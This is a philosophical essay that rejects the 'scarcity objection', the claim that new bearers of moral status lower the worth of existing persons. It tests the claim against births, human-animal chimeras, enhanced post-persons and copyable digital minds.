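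Compassion can begin to fail as soon as a second person is in need, according to later work by Slovic and the Swedish psychologist Daniel Västfjäll, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review. People also tend to be less willing to help the same number of people when the total in need is larger. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013), by Slovic, Västfjäll and two colleagues, describes this tendency as non-normative, meaning that it is a mistake.

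Variable value views can't justify these judgments. The two refugee camps are in the same world, so Ng's formula gives 4,500 similar lives the same value in either camp. The participants were responding to the size of the camp, which even someone who believes in diminishing value should ignore. If people value lives less against any large background, even an irrelevant one, they would probably feel that the eight-billionth life adds little even if it added as much as the first. That feeling is therefore poor evidence for the contribution reading, much as the cookie experiment weakened the evidence that rarity creates value.

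Still, the experiments don't explain everything. They are about saving people who already exist, and someone might think that saving lives has constant value while creating them has diminishing value. The case for variable value views also rests largely on the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit denies that it seems repugnant merely because we can't imagine large numbers. He argues that we don't have to picture a trillion drab lives to understand the belief that no number of them would be better than many very good ones.

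Numbing may well make people care less at first about the hundred-and-first torture victim too. But once they think about her, they tend to agree with Parfit that her suffering matters as much as the first victim's. Many people who think just as carefully about happy lives still feel that another matters less when billions already exist. If numbing were the whole explanation, we would expect reflection to correct both judgments. This gives some support to a variable value view of happy lives, though it isn't decisive, because suffering may be easier to imagine one victim at a time.

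The experiments provide even less support for the status reading. Nobody asked the participants whether poisoning the well in the larger camp would be less wrong, and few of them would probably have said yes.

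## What the objection implies for having children

A laboratory that creates an engineered person adds one bearer to the world, and so does a couple who have a baby. A newborn can't reason yet, but she can feel pain, and within a few years she will normally have the other capacities too. This is the basis of a parity argument against the scarcity objection:

1. A human birth adds a bearer, just as any other way of creating a person does.
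2. So if adding a bearer lowers everyone's worth, every birth lowers everyone's worth.
3. So if this is a reason against creating persons in other ways, it is an equally strong reason against having children.

World population grew by 69 million in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which uses United Nations data. At that rate, it grows by a hundred people about every 46 seconds. Anyone who objects to a laboratory creating a hundred engineered persons purely because of their number should find 46 seconds of ordinary population growth just as worrying.

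### Two centuries of growth

The human population took hundreds of thousands of years to reach a billion, according to the United Nations' *World Population Day* page. It reached that number around 1800. IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) puts the present figure at 8.3 billion, four times as many as a century ago. If each person's moral worth fell as the population grew, it would already have fallen over this period.

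Yet it is hard to find anyone whose claim not to be killed has weakened because more people were born. The populations of Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo will probably double between 2024 and 2054, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Their parliaments will have to plan for that growth, but it gives them no reason to shorten sentences for murder.

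Over the same two centuries, Western societies came to recognise many more people as having full moral status, including men without property, women and non-white people. Bostrom (2005) points this out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, in reply to the fear that enhanced persons would reduce other people's moral status. He thinks this fear rests on the idea that moral recognition is conserved, so that one group can gain it only if another loses it. History doesn't support that idea, although the evidence is about recognition rather than status itself, which people can have even if nobody recognises it. But the evidence does show that a society can take more people's claims seriously without taking anyone else's less seriously.

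UNFPA, the United Nations population agency, says it aims for a world in which "all 8 billion of us" can live "equal in dignity and rights". People can believe in this equality and still think that crowding has made some lives worse. In *The Dignity of Human Life*, Watt (2020) distinguishes a dignity that has no degrees and does not change over time from another sense in which our lives have value. In that second sense, Watt holds, the value of our lives is greater when they are longer and flourish more.

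A defender of the scarcity objection can still insist that everyone's claims have weakened, but too slightly for anyone to notice. They must then decide what to say about the people who caused the weakening, who are mostly parents.

### Accepting the result

A defender of the objection could accept that having children wrongs existing people. This is consistent, but it has strange consequences. Anyone who had a baby would owe an explanation to 8.3 billion strangers. And if people have always had a claim that nobody create more people, then those alive in 1800 had it too, and everyone born since exists because somebody violated it.

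The same reasoning applies to saving lives. A paramedic who restarts a man's heart leaves the world with one more bearer of moral status than it would otherwise have had, just as a birth does. The defender can reply that the man has a claim to be saved, whereas nobody has a claim to be created. That is a real difference, and it may well mean that the paramedic should save him. But if each bearer's existence lowers the worth of everyone else, the loss to others would still count against saving him, and it is hard to believe that this loss counts at all.

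Philosophers who discuss whether creating happy people is good often start from cases that a defender of the scarcity objection would have to call impossible. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would bring a woman called Eve into existence for sixty years of happiness with no suffering, without benefiting or harming anyone who exists independently of her. On what he calls the Person-Affecting View, Eve's happiness doesn't create a moral requirement to press the button, because if nobody presses it, there is no Eve to complain. Others think her happiness is a strong reason to press it. If the scarcity objection were right, both sides would have overlooked that pressing the button would reduce the worth of every existing person. However, the case seems coherent even to people who wouldn't press the button.

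### Exempting human births

One could also say that new humans don't lower human worth, and only nonhuman beings with moral status do. Whether this is prejudice depends on what humans would lose. If they would lose the distinction of being the only known species of persons, the exemption makes sense, because another human baby leaves that distinction intact. But then the number of newcomers hardly matters, because one reasoning Martian would end the distinction and eight billion more would not affect it further.

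If humans would lose moral status, the defender must explain why a birth on another planet lowers the nurse's status while a birth in Osaka doesn't, although both children will have the same capacities. Saying that only one of them is human isn't enough. In *On the Moral Status of Humanized Chimeras*, Ravelingien, Braeckman and Legge (2011) argue that the difficulty with human dignity is showing why the properties that only humans have matter morally, and especially why it matters that they are human, rather than listing those properties.

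Palacios-González compares speciesism with racism and sexism because all of them draw moral conclusions from a morally insignificant fact. He argues that if we met Spock, the Vulcan from *Star Trek*, we would accept that killing him was equivalent to killing a human person. The exemption for human births seems speciesist in this sense. A nationalist could say with as much justification that only foreign births lower the worth of his compatriots.

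The defender might answer that partiality isn't always prejudice. Parents may favour their own children, and perhaps humans may favour other humans. But a father who favours his daughter doesn't have to believe that the neighbours' children make her worth less. Even if partiality could give us a reason to care more about the baby in Osaka, it couldn't explain how the other baby makes anyone's moral status less valuable.

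One can also believe in a special human dignity without making this exemption. *The nature and basis of human dignity* argues that all human beings, including those who can't yet reason or no longer can, are equal in fundamental dignity because of their rational nature. A Vulcan with a rational nature would presumably have the same dignity, and his arrival wouldn't change the nurse's own nature.

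The exemption also reverses the way scarcity usually works. Finding more Inverted Jennies lowers the price of each one, but finding a new kind of misprint lowers it much less, if at all. So if the nurse's worth came from rarity, we would expect other humans to threaten it more than aliens would, and an identical twin to threaten it most. Kamm holds that respect for persons would have the same basis even if everybody had the same genes and observable traits, because each would still be a self-conscious being who could respond to reasons.

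### Replacing the dead

Births still far outnumber deaths worldwide, so a defender could not rely on the reply that births only replace deaths and leave the number of bearers unchanged. Women now have about 2.2 children each on average, down from four in the mid-1970s, but the population is still growing because, as dpa-AFX explains, the large generations born earlier have reached childbearing age.

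Deaths outnumber births in some countries, including Germany. Its population shrank by 0.1 per cent in 2025, to 83.5 million, because immigration didn't make up the difference. But if the number of persons in the world is what matters, that decline doesn't excuse German parents for having children.

The excuse that new children only replace the dead may become available later. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak this century, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier, and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A defender who relied on replacement would then have to say that parents in 2070 wronged everybody but parents in 2090 did the same thing without wronging anyone. The excuse would also cover creating engineered persons, since they could replace the dead just as babies can.

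Even in a stable population, the excuse overlooks what would happen without the births. Someone who keeps topping up a leaking bath can't claim to have no effect on the water level, because it would fall if he stopped. Likewise, if having fewer bearers would raise everyone's worth, each birth in a stable population would keep existing people's worth lower than it would otherwise have been. (On the version where worth depends on how many persons have ever lived, deaths don't make room for anyone, and the excuse doesn't even get started.)

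### The value of family life

The most natural reply is that births do lower everyone's worth a little, but family life is valuable enough to make up for it. People often accept such trade-offs. A wedding party keeps the neighbours awake, but most of them would agree that the couple may hold it.

But the other beings in the examples that are supposed to trouble us can have families too. The second species of persons may love their children as much as we love ours, and a couple might raise an engineered child as their own. This reply would therefore permit many of the creations that the objection was meant to forbid.

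The appeal to family life also doesn't cover every human birth. Suppose a woman dies in childbirth, no relative comes forward and the baby grows up in a children's home. This child has much less family life to offset the supposed loss, but nobody would say that strangers have more reason to complain about this child's existence than about anyone else's.

Another problem is that a defender of the objection needs the loss to be small enough to excuse parents but large enough to condemn anyone else who creates a person. If each birth takes something serious from 8.3 billion people without their consent, it isn't obvious that even great happiness for the parents could justify it. People usually aren't permitted to sacrifice the basic rights of others for a fuller family life. If the loss is so small that the joy of having a child easily outweighs it, then a modest benefit to somebody would also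 outweigh it when a laboratory creates a person.

### Antinatalism and the environment

Antinatalists also hold that it is wrong to have children. Their best-known defender is the philosopher David Benatar, who wrote in 1997 that "being brought to existence is not a benefit but always a harm" (quoted in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, 2025). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. On this view, a child who is never born avoids all the pain of life and doesn't miss its pleasures.

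Many philosophers reject this asymmetry, partly because it implies that a wonderful life with a single pinprick harms the person who lives it. Benatar's argument is about harm to the child, while the scarcity objection is about the child's effect on everyone else. If a child could live without any pain, Benatar's argument would no longer count against creating her, but the scarcity objection still would.

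Environmental arguments for smaller families concern harm to other people, but they depend on what the child will use. Population Connection (2026), a group that campaigns to end population growth, links growth to climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution and the depletion of natural resources. It recommends girls' education and better access to family planning. These arguments would be much weaker if new people depleted no resources and left no waste. They also apply to people without children who consume a lot, for example by flying every weekend.

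Environmental reasons against having a child are stronger for some births than for others, whereas under the scarcity objection every birth counts the same, because each adds one bearer of moral status. The demographer Frank Swiaczny told dpa-AFX that the richest tenth of the world's people are responsible for about half of resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On average, then, someone in the richest tenth uses at least twenty-five times as much as someone in the poorer half. So there is usually a much stronger environmental reason against a birth in a rich suburb of Munich than against one in a poor district of Mogadishu.

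Crowding also affects the arguments differently. Suppose the only two people on a fertile planet have a child. Resources are plentiful, so the environmental argument barely applies, but Benatar's argument applies as much as it does anywhere. On the simplest version of the scarcity objection, where worth is inversely proportional to the number of persons, each parent loses a third of their worth. With 8.3 billion people alive, one more birth reduces each person's worth by only about one part in 8.3 billion. So this version gives the strongest objection to a birth when the world is almost empty, whereas people who worry about overpopulation are concerned about births in a crowded world.

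### Smaller shares, equal claims

On the share reading, the scarcity objection claims only that more people can mean less for each. Isaac Asimov said in an interview that one individual matters less as numbers grow, and he compared the world to a flat with two bathrooms. If two people live there, each can use a bathroom whenever they like, but twenty people would need a timetable. He was right that they would have to wait, but a third bathroom would shorten the wait, and nobody thinks it would restore lost moral status.

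Newcomers can also add to what there is to share. Suppose an island has a hundred residents, two hundred hectares of farmland and one doctor, who sees patients for forty hours a week. Sixty of the residents work, and each pays €5,000 a year towards public services. Then twenty-five babies are born. Twenty years later, they all work and pay the same tax, and one of them is the island's second doctor. For simplicity, suppose that nobody dies and the original sixty keep working.

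| Share per resident | Before the births | While the children are small | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 2.0 hectares | 1.6 hectares | 1.6 hectares |
| Doctors' time per week | 24 minutes | 19 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Public money per year | €3,000 | €2,400 | €3,400 |

While the children are small, every share falls by a fifth. After they grow up, each resident gets 60 per cent more of a doctor's time and 13 per cent more public money than before the births, but her share of the land is still smaller, because people don't produce land, at least not quickly. If a resident's worth were her share of what the island has, it would have risen a lot measured by doctors' time, risen a little measured by public money and fallen measured by land, all at the same time.

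The newcomers' claims are as good as anyone's, as in the town that shared its oil revenue. If the hundred earlier residents kept two hectares each, the other twenty-five would have no farmland. Being there first wouldn't justify this, at least if everyone depends on the land to live. But equal claims don't always require equal amounts. A resident with diabetes may need an hour of the doctor's time when her neighbour needs none, and giving it to her doesn't imply that she is worth more than he is.

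The same loss could happen without any births. Suppose the island still had a hundred residents and a storm washed forty hectares into the sea. Each resident's share of the farmland would again fall from 2 hectares to 1.6. The islanders might need to grow different crops, buy food from the mainland or change the rules about who farms what, but they wouldn't wonder whether the storm had made them matter less. The same responses are sensible when births cause the loss.

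Real populations have both of the island's stages at once. In countries where many young people are about to reach working age, Swiaczny sees a chance of a "demographic dividend", since a large workforce and low social spending can encourage investment and growth. In ageing countries, there are fewer workers for each pensioner, which puts pressure on pensions and health care. There, having fewer children can eventually leave everyone with a smaller share. (Political influence is also a share, and it would shrink quickly if some voters could copy themselves.)

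Shortages still matter. As many as 720 million people faced hunger in 2024, according to Population Connection. Experts cited by dpa-AFX think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions, but not under present ones. Shortages leave a hungry person's claim to food unmet, but they don't weaken it. If population growth weakened that claim, hunger would be less unjust in a crowded world than in a sparsely populated one, and governments could make it less unjust by letting the population grow.

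The size of people's shares can even be a decisive reason to have fewer children. If the island could feed only 110 people, its residents would be wrong to ignore this when planning their families. With 125 people, each would have a full claim to eat, but there wouldn't be enough food to meet every claim.

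## Chimeras and enhanced humans

In 2000, the stem cell biologist Irving Weissman was considering an experiment on a strain of mice whose neurons die a few days before birth. He proposed transplanting human brain stem cells into the fetuses just before the neurons died, and hoped to produce a living mouse with human neurons. A brain that small probably would not do much reasoning, even with human cells. But if human cells gave a larger animal a mind like ours, scientists would have added a bearer of moral status to the world.

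### Human cells in animal brains

A chimera has cells from two or more organisms, and each cell has genes from only one of them. Women become chimeras naturally when they acquire cells from their fetuses during pregnancy, and someone with a pig's heart valve is technically a chimera too. Most chimeras that researchers create raise no question about new bearers of moral status. *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* (Porsdam Mann, Sun and Hermerén, 2019) describes mice with human lymphoid tissue, which made better models of AIDS because they developed the human T cells that HIV attacks. *The Ethics of Creating and Using Human-Animal Chimeras* raises the prospect of using pigs to grow organs that a patient's immune system would not reject, but having a human kidney would not make a pig any more able to plan for its future.

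Neural tissue is different because transplanting it may also transfer abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which researchers moved part of a quail embryo's neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord, into a chick embryo. The chick later made quail calls. In 2001, Su-Chun Zhang and colleagues reported that human neural cells had settled in several regions of the brains of newborn mice.

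In 2007, another group of scientists called the risk of accidentally creating a rodent with higher human brain function "negligible". Six years later, mice with human glial cells, which support neurons, learned and remembered better than their litter-mates. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that the mice's abilities were still far from human, and that small skulls and short pregnancies limit what human cells can do in most animals. They think a primate with human neural tissue would be the most likely to have human-like capacities.

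### Turning a research animal into a person

Karpowicz, Cohen and van der Kooy are the best-known defenders of the view that creating some chimeras would violate human dignity. In *It is ethical to transplant human stem cells into nonhuman embryos* (2004), they suggest how scientists can do chimera research ethically, and they object only to chimeras with human-like mental capacities. Besides their claim that creating such a chimera would leave humans less able to exercise their own capacities, they give several other arguments, which Palacios-González quotes and answers.

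They first suggest that chimeras risk denying human dignity by combining the capacities of humans and animals. Palacios-González asks us to imagine a woman whose doctors treat her memory disorder with modified elephant neural stem cells. She may combine human and animal capacities, but it is hard to see how this denies anyone's dignity. If scientists instead gave a pig embryo enough human cells to develop a human-like mind, they would not deny the embryo's dignity, because it had none, and they would create a being with dignity. The objection is to mixing, not to the number of beings with dignity, so it would apply even to the first chimera but not to the eight billion persons on the other planet.

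Karpowicz and his colleagues also argue that transferring human mental capacities into a research subject undermines human dignity, because experimenting on the resulting animal might be equivalent to experimenting on a human person. Palacios-González replies with the case of a premature baby born without most of her brain. An experimental transplant of human stem cells that allowed her to develop normally would transfer human capacities into a research subject, but it would be a wonderful thing to do for her. So the wrong must lie in what researchers do to the subject afterwards, not in the transfer itself.

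The argument by Karpowicz and his colleagues conflicts with the scarcity objection. It assumes that an experiment on the chimera would be as serious a wrong as the same experiment on a human. If each new being with moral status lowered everyone's, both experiments would be slightly less serious wrongs once the chimera existed. Their argument therefore requires moral status to keep its full strength when a new being acquires it.

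Their 2005 paper makes the related argument that a chimera used in place of humans, in experiments that would be unethical on humans, could not fully exercise its capacities. Palacios-González answers that researchers don't have to treat the chimera that way, even if they created it for that purpose. If someone had a child in order to perform harmful experiments on her, the experiments would still be wrong, and a chimera with the same capacities would have the same claim against such experiments. He also argues that slaves who have children don't violate dignity, even if they know that others will enslave the children.

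The comparison with slaves is not quite fair to the objection, because a laboratory that creates a chimera to experiment on it is more like a slaveholder who breeds slaves than like the parents. The slaveholder can't defend the breeding by pointing out that he could, in principle, free the children.

The worry about treatment is also more practical than Palacios-González's reply suggests. Robert Streiffer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chimeras, points out that committees overseeing animal research accept almost any valid research aim as a reason to sacrifice an animal's most basic interests. These committees would probably apply the same rules to a chimera with full moral status. If researchers gave the chimera the protection it was owed, they would lose most of their reason for creating it, since scientists usually use animals for experiments they are not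 allowed to do on people.

Researchers might reply that the chimera lives better than an ordinary laboratory monkey. Streiffer compares this to an employer who pays a worker more than she could get elsewhere but less than justice requires. The employer still owes her the difference. Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly conclude that creating a chimera with full moral status isn't wrong in itself, but becomes wrong if people then treat it as having a lower status or if the risks are likely to outweigh the benefits. This objection depends on how each chimera is treated, regardless of how many there are.

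### A mind in the wrong body

The most disturbing case Karpowicz and his colleagues discuss is a whole human brain in another primate's body. They argue that researchers denigrate human dignity if they give an animal some of the physical parts needed for human capacities but put those parts in a body where they barely function. In their view, the maker of such a chimera "would do even worse" than torturers and enslavers, who stop people from exercising their capacities, by diminishing or eliminating the capacities themselves.

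Palacios-González and de Melo-Martín both object that nobody can diminish capacities that don't yet exist. Palacios-González adds the case of someone who loses all her higher capacities in an accident. If a doctor restores some of the tissue those capacities depend on, but it can do very little in her body, the doctor hasn't insulted her dignity. Streiffer gives the example of a vet who stitches up a mouse. This restores the mouse's blood pressure, which is also necessary for reasoning, though the mouse will never reason. Nobody thinks this violates dignity.

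These replies work if the chimera's brain grows from stem cells, but not if surgeons take it from a living woman, because her capacities already existed and she might wake up unable to speak. A mind that grew in the animal's body could also be miserable there. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that a being with greater awareness might suffer greatly if it couldn't express itself.

Josephine Johnston and Christopher Eliot argue that creating a "compromised" human or part-human is cruel to the creature. Palacios-González answers with the non-identity problem. If the creature would otherwise never have existed, creating it harms it only if its life isn't worth living. This answer is less convincing when the animal already exists, as Zhang's newborn mice did, because scientists could leave it alone. In either case, the objection is about how one creature's life goes, and the existence of others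 with the same capacities doesn't affect that, except perhaps by giving it company.

### The dignity of humanity as a whole

De Melo-Martín comes closer to saying that existing humans could lose something if new kinds of beings gained moral status. In *Chimeras and human dignity*, she proposes that chimeras might threaten the dignity of humanity rather than of any individual. She thinks that experimenting on ordinary human beings would threaten the dignity of all humans, because "all humans would be diminished by engaging in or condoning such activities". In her view, the same would be true if researchers created chimeras that had human-like minds but were unable to flourish.

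Palacios-González replies that not all humans would engage in or condone this. Many would protest, as they do against torture and the hunting of dolphins. De Melo-Martín could answer that people sometimes feel ashamed of what their country does even when they opposed it. But "diminished" then means something like "disgraced", and it is no less wrong to kill the citizens of a disgraced nation.

Her comparison also shows that the problem doesn't come from the number of beings with moral status. Researchers who experiment on ordinary humans don't create any new beings with that status, yet she thinks they diminish humanity in the same way. The two cases have the researchers' behavior in common.

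She also thinks society probably wouldn't pay for chimeras to develop their capacities fully, and that this failure would threaten the dignity of all human beings. Palacios-González replies that, by this standard, humanity's dignity has always been under threat, since most societies don't fully develop everyone's capacities. He adds that a rich country might cut school budgets to prevent a climate catastrophe without violating anyone's dignity. If she means only that chimeras should get adequate resources, he agrees, but he thinks a failure to provide them would diminish only the people who took part in it or condoned it.

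### Doubt about who has dignity

Calum MacKellar and David Jones worry about beings whose status nobody can determine, in a book that Palacios-González quotes. They argue that if people denied such a being the dignity it was due, the dignity of every individual in "the whole global network" would come into question, because the network would no longer be consistent or dependable.

Palacios-González thinks history refutes this, because slaveholders denied the dignity of slaves for centuries without putting their own in doubt. MacKellar and Jones might mean that the slaveholder couldn't consistently justify his own claims, since any good reason for respecting him was also a reason for respecting his slaves. That is true, but it shows that he should have freed them, not that anyone was permitted to enslave him.

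They worry that uncertainty about moral status leads to mistakes. A single chimera of doubtful status could raise this worry, but adding eight billion beings who were obviously persons would not.

Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis had described a similar worry in 2003, without endorsing it. The worry was that if a creature were neither clearly human nor clearly an animal, people wouldn't know whether killing it for food was murder. Patent officials have already faced a version of this problem. In 1998, Stuart Newman and Jeremy Rifkin tried to patent a broad range of chimeras, partly to force the United States Patent Office to say what counts as human. The office rejected the application, in part because it covered human beings, but didn't explain how to tell whether a chimera is human.

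Streiffer doubts that such cases would cause much confusion. A chimera that argued about justice would clearly be a person, whatever its species. Unclear cases needn't cast doubt on clear ones either, just as the existence of intersex people doesn't make anyone doubt that a brother is a male sibling. Clarke and Savulescu add in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that many people are already confused about the status of embryos and of adults in a persistent vegetative state. They expect brain organoids, miniature organs grown from human stem cells, to cause more confusion. Someone who wonders whether an organoid feels anything has a good reason to be careful with it, but that reason is the organoid's possible pain, not the nurse's status.

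None of these arguments depends on the premise that common things are worth less. Apart from the comparison with a growing club, the closest is an objection about diplomas that Streiffer considers. If a university gives diplomas to people who haven't earned them, everyone else's diploma loses value, and perhaps human status would lose value if "lesser animals" got it too. He answers that a chimera with the relevant capacities would deserve the status as much as humans do. The diplomas in this example also lose value because some are unearned, not because there are more of them. Even a few unearned diplomas make a diploma weaker evidence that its holder has learned something, while a thousand more well-taught graduates would not.

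### Is there a status above personhood?

Enhancement could also produce new kinds of beings with moral status. Suppose an implant lets a man remember every page he reads and follow proofs that defeat the best mathematicians. According to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, he has better abilities than other people but the same moral status. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Once someone can reason about what to do and take part in holding people accountable, how well she does these things makes no difference to her status. This explains why slow reasoners have the same status as quick ones.

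Buchanan also finds it hard to see what a higher status would involve. Persons are already inviolable, and attempts to describe a superior being seem to describe only a cleverer person. He grants that this could be a failure of imagination, but he remains unconvinced until someone explains what the higher threshold would be. If Buchanan is right, the enhanced man is the nurse's equal, and his existence lowers her status no more than that of a baby in Osaka does.

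In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar replies that there can be more than one threshold on the same scale. A language school may put students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, and only a large improvement moves them up. Likewise, all human persons could share one moral status, and post-persons could have a higher one.

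Agar borrows an argument from McMahan to explain how anyone could be more protected than an inviolable person. Most people accept that it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop an accident that would destroy a town. So sacrificing a person is very hard to justify, but not impossible, and sacrificing some other being could be even harder to justify. If saving some number of innocent lives would justify sacrificing one person, saving the same number might not justify sacrificing a post-person.

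Agar argues that nobody can describe the higher threshold because it would consist of a cognitive capacity. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can produce the main steps of the proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood the reasoning of post-persons could do some of it, and so would already be a post-person.

This makes higher statuses possible, but it doesn't show that any exist. Agar argues by induction that they do. There are already three levels, which belong to rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so he thinks there are probably more levels above ours. But three cases are not many, and the first is having no moral status at all. The steps between the levels also look like differences in kind, since sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and persons can ask for a justification, unlike sheep. It isn't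 clear that reasoning much better would be another difference in kind.

### What persons might lose

Agar argues against creating post-persons because he fears that morality would allow them to do a great deal of harm to ordinary persons. His argument doesn't assume that post-persons would be cruel, since he supposes that they would treat ordinary persons exactly as morality allows.

Few people think scientists may kill one person in an experiment to greatly benefit others. Agar considers whether this is because persons are capable of practical reason or because they have the highest status of anyone involved. Only the second explanation would stop applying to humans if post-persons existed. He prefers it because beings of higher status generally seem permitted to use those below them. For example, people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases. Post-persons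 might therefore be permitted to experiment on humans. Agar also thinks humans would be unlikely to get much in return, since no doctor would put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient.

If the second explanation is correct, it is an exception to the claim that newcomers leave existing persons' protection unchanged. But the example of the monkeys doesn't support it over the first explanation, because monkeys both lack persons' practical reason and rank below persons. To test the two explanations separately, we would need a being that reasons as persons do but ranks below some other being, and we know of none.

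A case involving only sheep counts against the second explanation. Suppose a vet painlessly kills one sheep to test a supplement that would make thousands of other sheep healthier. Sheep have the highest status of any beings affected, so the second explanation implies that the sheep should be as protected as a person among persons. Yet most people who accept animal experiments would accept this one. This suggests that persons are protected because of something about them, not because no one has higher status.

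Clarke and Savulescu report a further dispute about whether Agar's conclusion follows. Ingmar Persson (not the Persson who wrote about synthetic life) accuses Agar of bias towards ordinary humans. Persson argues that if post-persons sacrificed humans only when morality permitted it, no one could morally object, and it would be good, other things being equal, to create post-persons. Agar answers that justice gives priority to the worst off, who would be the humans. His better reply may be that the humans' complaint is against whoever created the post-persons, just as people who lose their homes to a rising sea can blame those who let it rise but not the officials who ration the remaining land fairly.

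### One superior or eight billion equals

The danger Agar describes comes from the newcomers' higher status, not their number. The nurse would still have the highest moral status if eight billion equals arrived, and nobody would gain permission to experiment on her. But she would no longer have the highest status if even one post-person arrived. If that post-person fell ill with a disease that only research on human subjects could help to cure, the nurse might, on Agar's view, be an acceptable subject.

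The nurse could be worse off even if others were only suspected of having a higher status. Clarke and Savulescu imagine that a human and a cognitively superior post-human are both about to die, and that a rescuer can save only one. The rescuer doesn't know whether the post-human has a higher status. They argue that she should save the post-human, since this can't be wrong if the two are equals and may be required if they aren't. One could object that equals deserve an equal chance, so always saving the post-human would be unfair if the two were equals. Either way, eight billion strangers whom everyone knew to be the nurse's equals would not put her at this disadvantage.

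The number of post-persons and the number of humans would still affect how much danger she was in. A million post-persons would presumably need more experimental subjects than one would. But additional humans would make her safer. If post-persons chose one human a year by lot, her annual risk of being chosen would be one in ten thousand if there were ten thousand humans, and one in eight billion if there were eight billion.

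## Artificial minds and beings that can be copied

Scientists would have to grow each chimera separately, but anyone with enough computers can copy a program thousands of times in an afternoon. If programs ever had moral status, the number of beings with that status could rise faster than it ever has. This makes programs the hardest test for the claim that adding beings with moral status does not reduce the worth of those who already have it.

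### Does it matter that a person is artificial?

The reasoning that settled the status of the second species comes from an argument about machines, which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*:

1. If two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains this.
2. There are possible AIs that do not differ from human beings in any such respect.
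3. So there are possible AIs that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

Schwitzgebel and Garza have in mind AIs that can reason as generally as humans do and feel joy and suffering. Their argument doesn't specify which differences are morally relevant, so a Kantian can choose differences in rational capacities and a utilitarian can choose differences in the capacity for pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly, so being made of silicon matters only if it changes how someone thinks, feels or relates to others.

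Most opponents attack the second premise, perhaps by claiming that no machine could be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that even the best-known critics of AI have not shown this. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand English. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument needs only one possible AI of the right kind, so the failure of one design doesn't refute it.

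The argument is about the newcomer's own status, so it doesn't address the scarcity objection, which is about everyone else's. But the parity argument about births does, and it extends to machines. If a baby's arrival doesn't lower the nurse's status, neither does the arrival of an AI with the same capacities, unless being artificial itself makes a difference.

It is hard to see what difference being artificial could make. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine replacing a person's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that contribute to her psychology exactly as the old ones did. If no single replacement takes away any of her rights, she still has all of them when her whole brain is artificial. Suppose surgeons do this to the nurse over several years. Anyone who thinks artificial persons lower other people's status must say that her colleagues lost some during these operations, although there were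 no more persons than before and she behaved just as she always had. (Some philosophers doubt that her consciousness would survive. If it didn't, there would be one bearer fewer, and the scarcity objection would imply that her colleagues had gained.)

### Are there any artificial moral patients now?

Philosophers disagree about whether any current AI system is a moral patient. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe that most philosophers think the answer depends on sentience, and they see no sign of consensus on whether an AI could be sentient. They prefer to ask whether an AI could be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense. Rawls thought that equal citizens need two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life).

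Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have both powers without feeling anything. They don't think today's AI agents have these powers or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously, but they think engineers may soon be able to design systems with them.

Persson holds that a being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it. Someone who agrees may wonder how anyone could wrong a system that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that we should care about people's welfare only because self-governing agents choose it. If they are right, a future system could be a person without being sentient. A much simpler system could be a moral patient without any sense of justice if sentience is enough for moral status.

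### Copying one mind a thousand times

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if some digital minds had moral status. They point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

Suppose a republic has 999 human citizens and one digital citizen, Juno, whom everybody accepts as a person. The government divides €12 million a year equally among its citizens. A human needs €9,000 a year to live, while Juno needs only €300 for electricity and hardware. Juno then makes a thousand copies of herself. The government could treat every copy as a full citizen, or it could make Juno and her copies share one vote and one payment.

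| | Before copying | Every copy is a full citizen | Copies share Juno's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each human's claim not to be killed | Full | Full | Full |
| Each human's share of the vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Humans' share of all votes | 99.9% | 49.95% | 99.9% |
| Yearly payment to each human | €12,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 |
| Yearly payment to each digital mind | €12,000 | €6,000 | About €12 |

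The copies do not change the moral status of the republic's postman, and killing him is as wrong after the copying as it was before. But if every copy is a full citizen, the digital minds have a majority of two and he can no longer live on his payment, so he has much less influence and income.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds became very numerous, an equal basic income could fall below what humans need to survive, and democratic principles would give the huge digital majority control over taxes and property. But they argue that restrictions on copying needn't be discriminatory, because rules that would be acceptable for humans with similar reproductive powers may be acceptable for digital minds too. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how fast they did so, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit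 enough money to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates.

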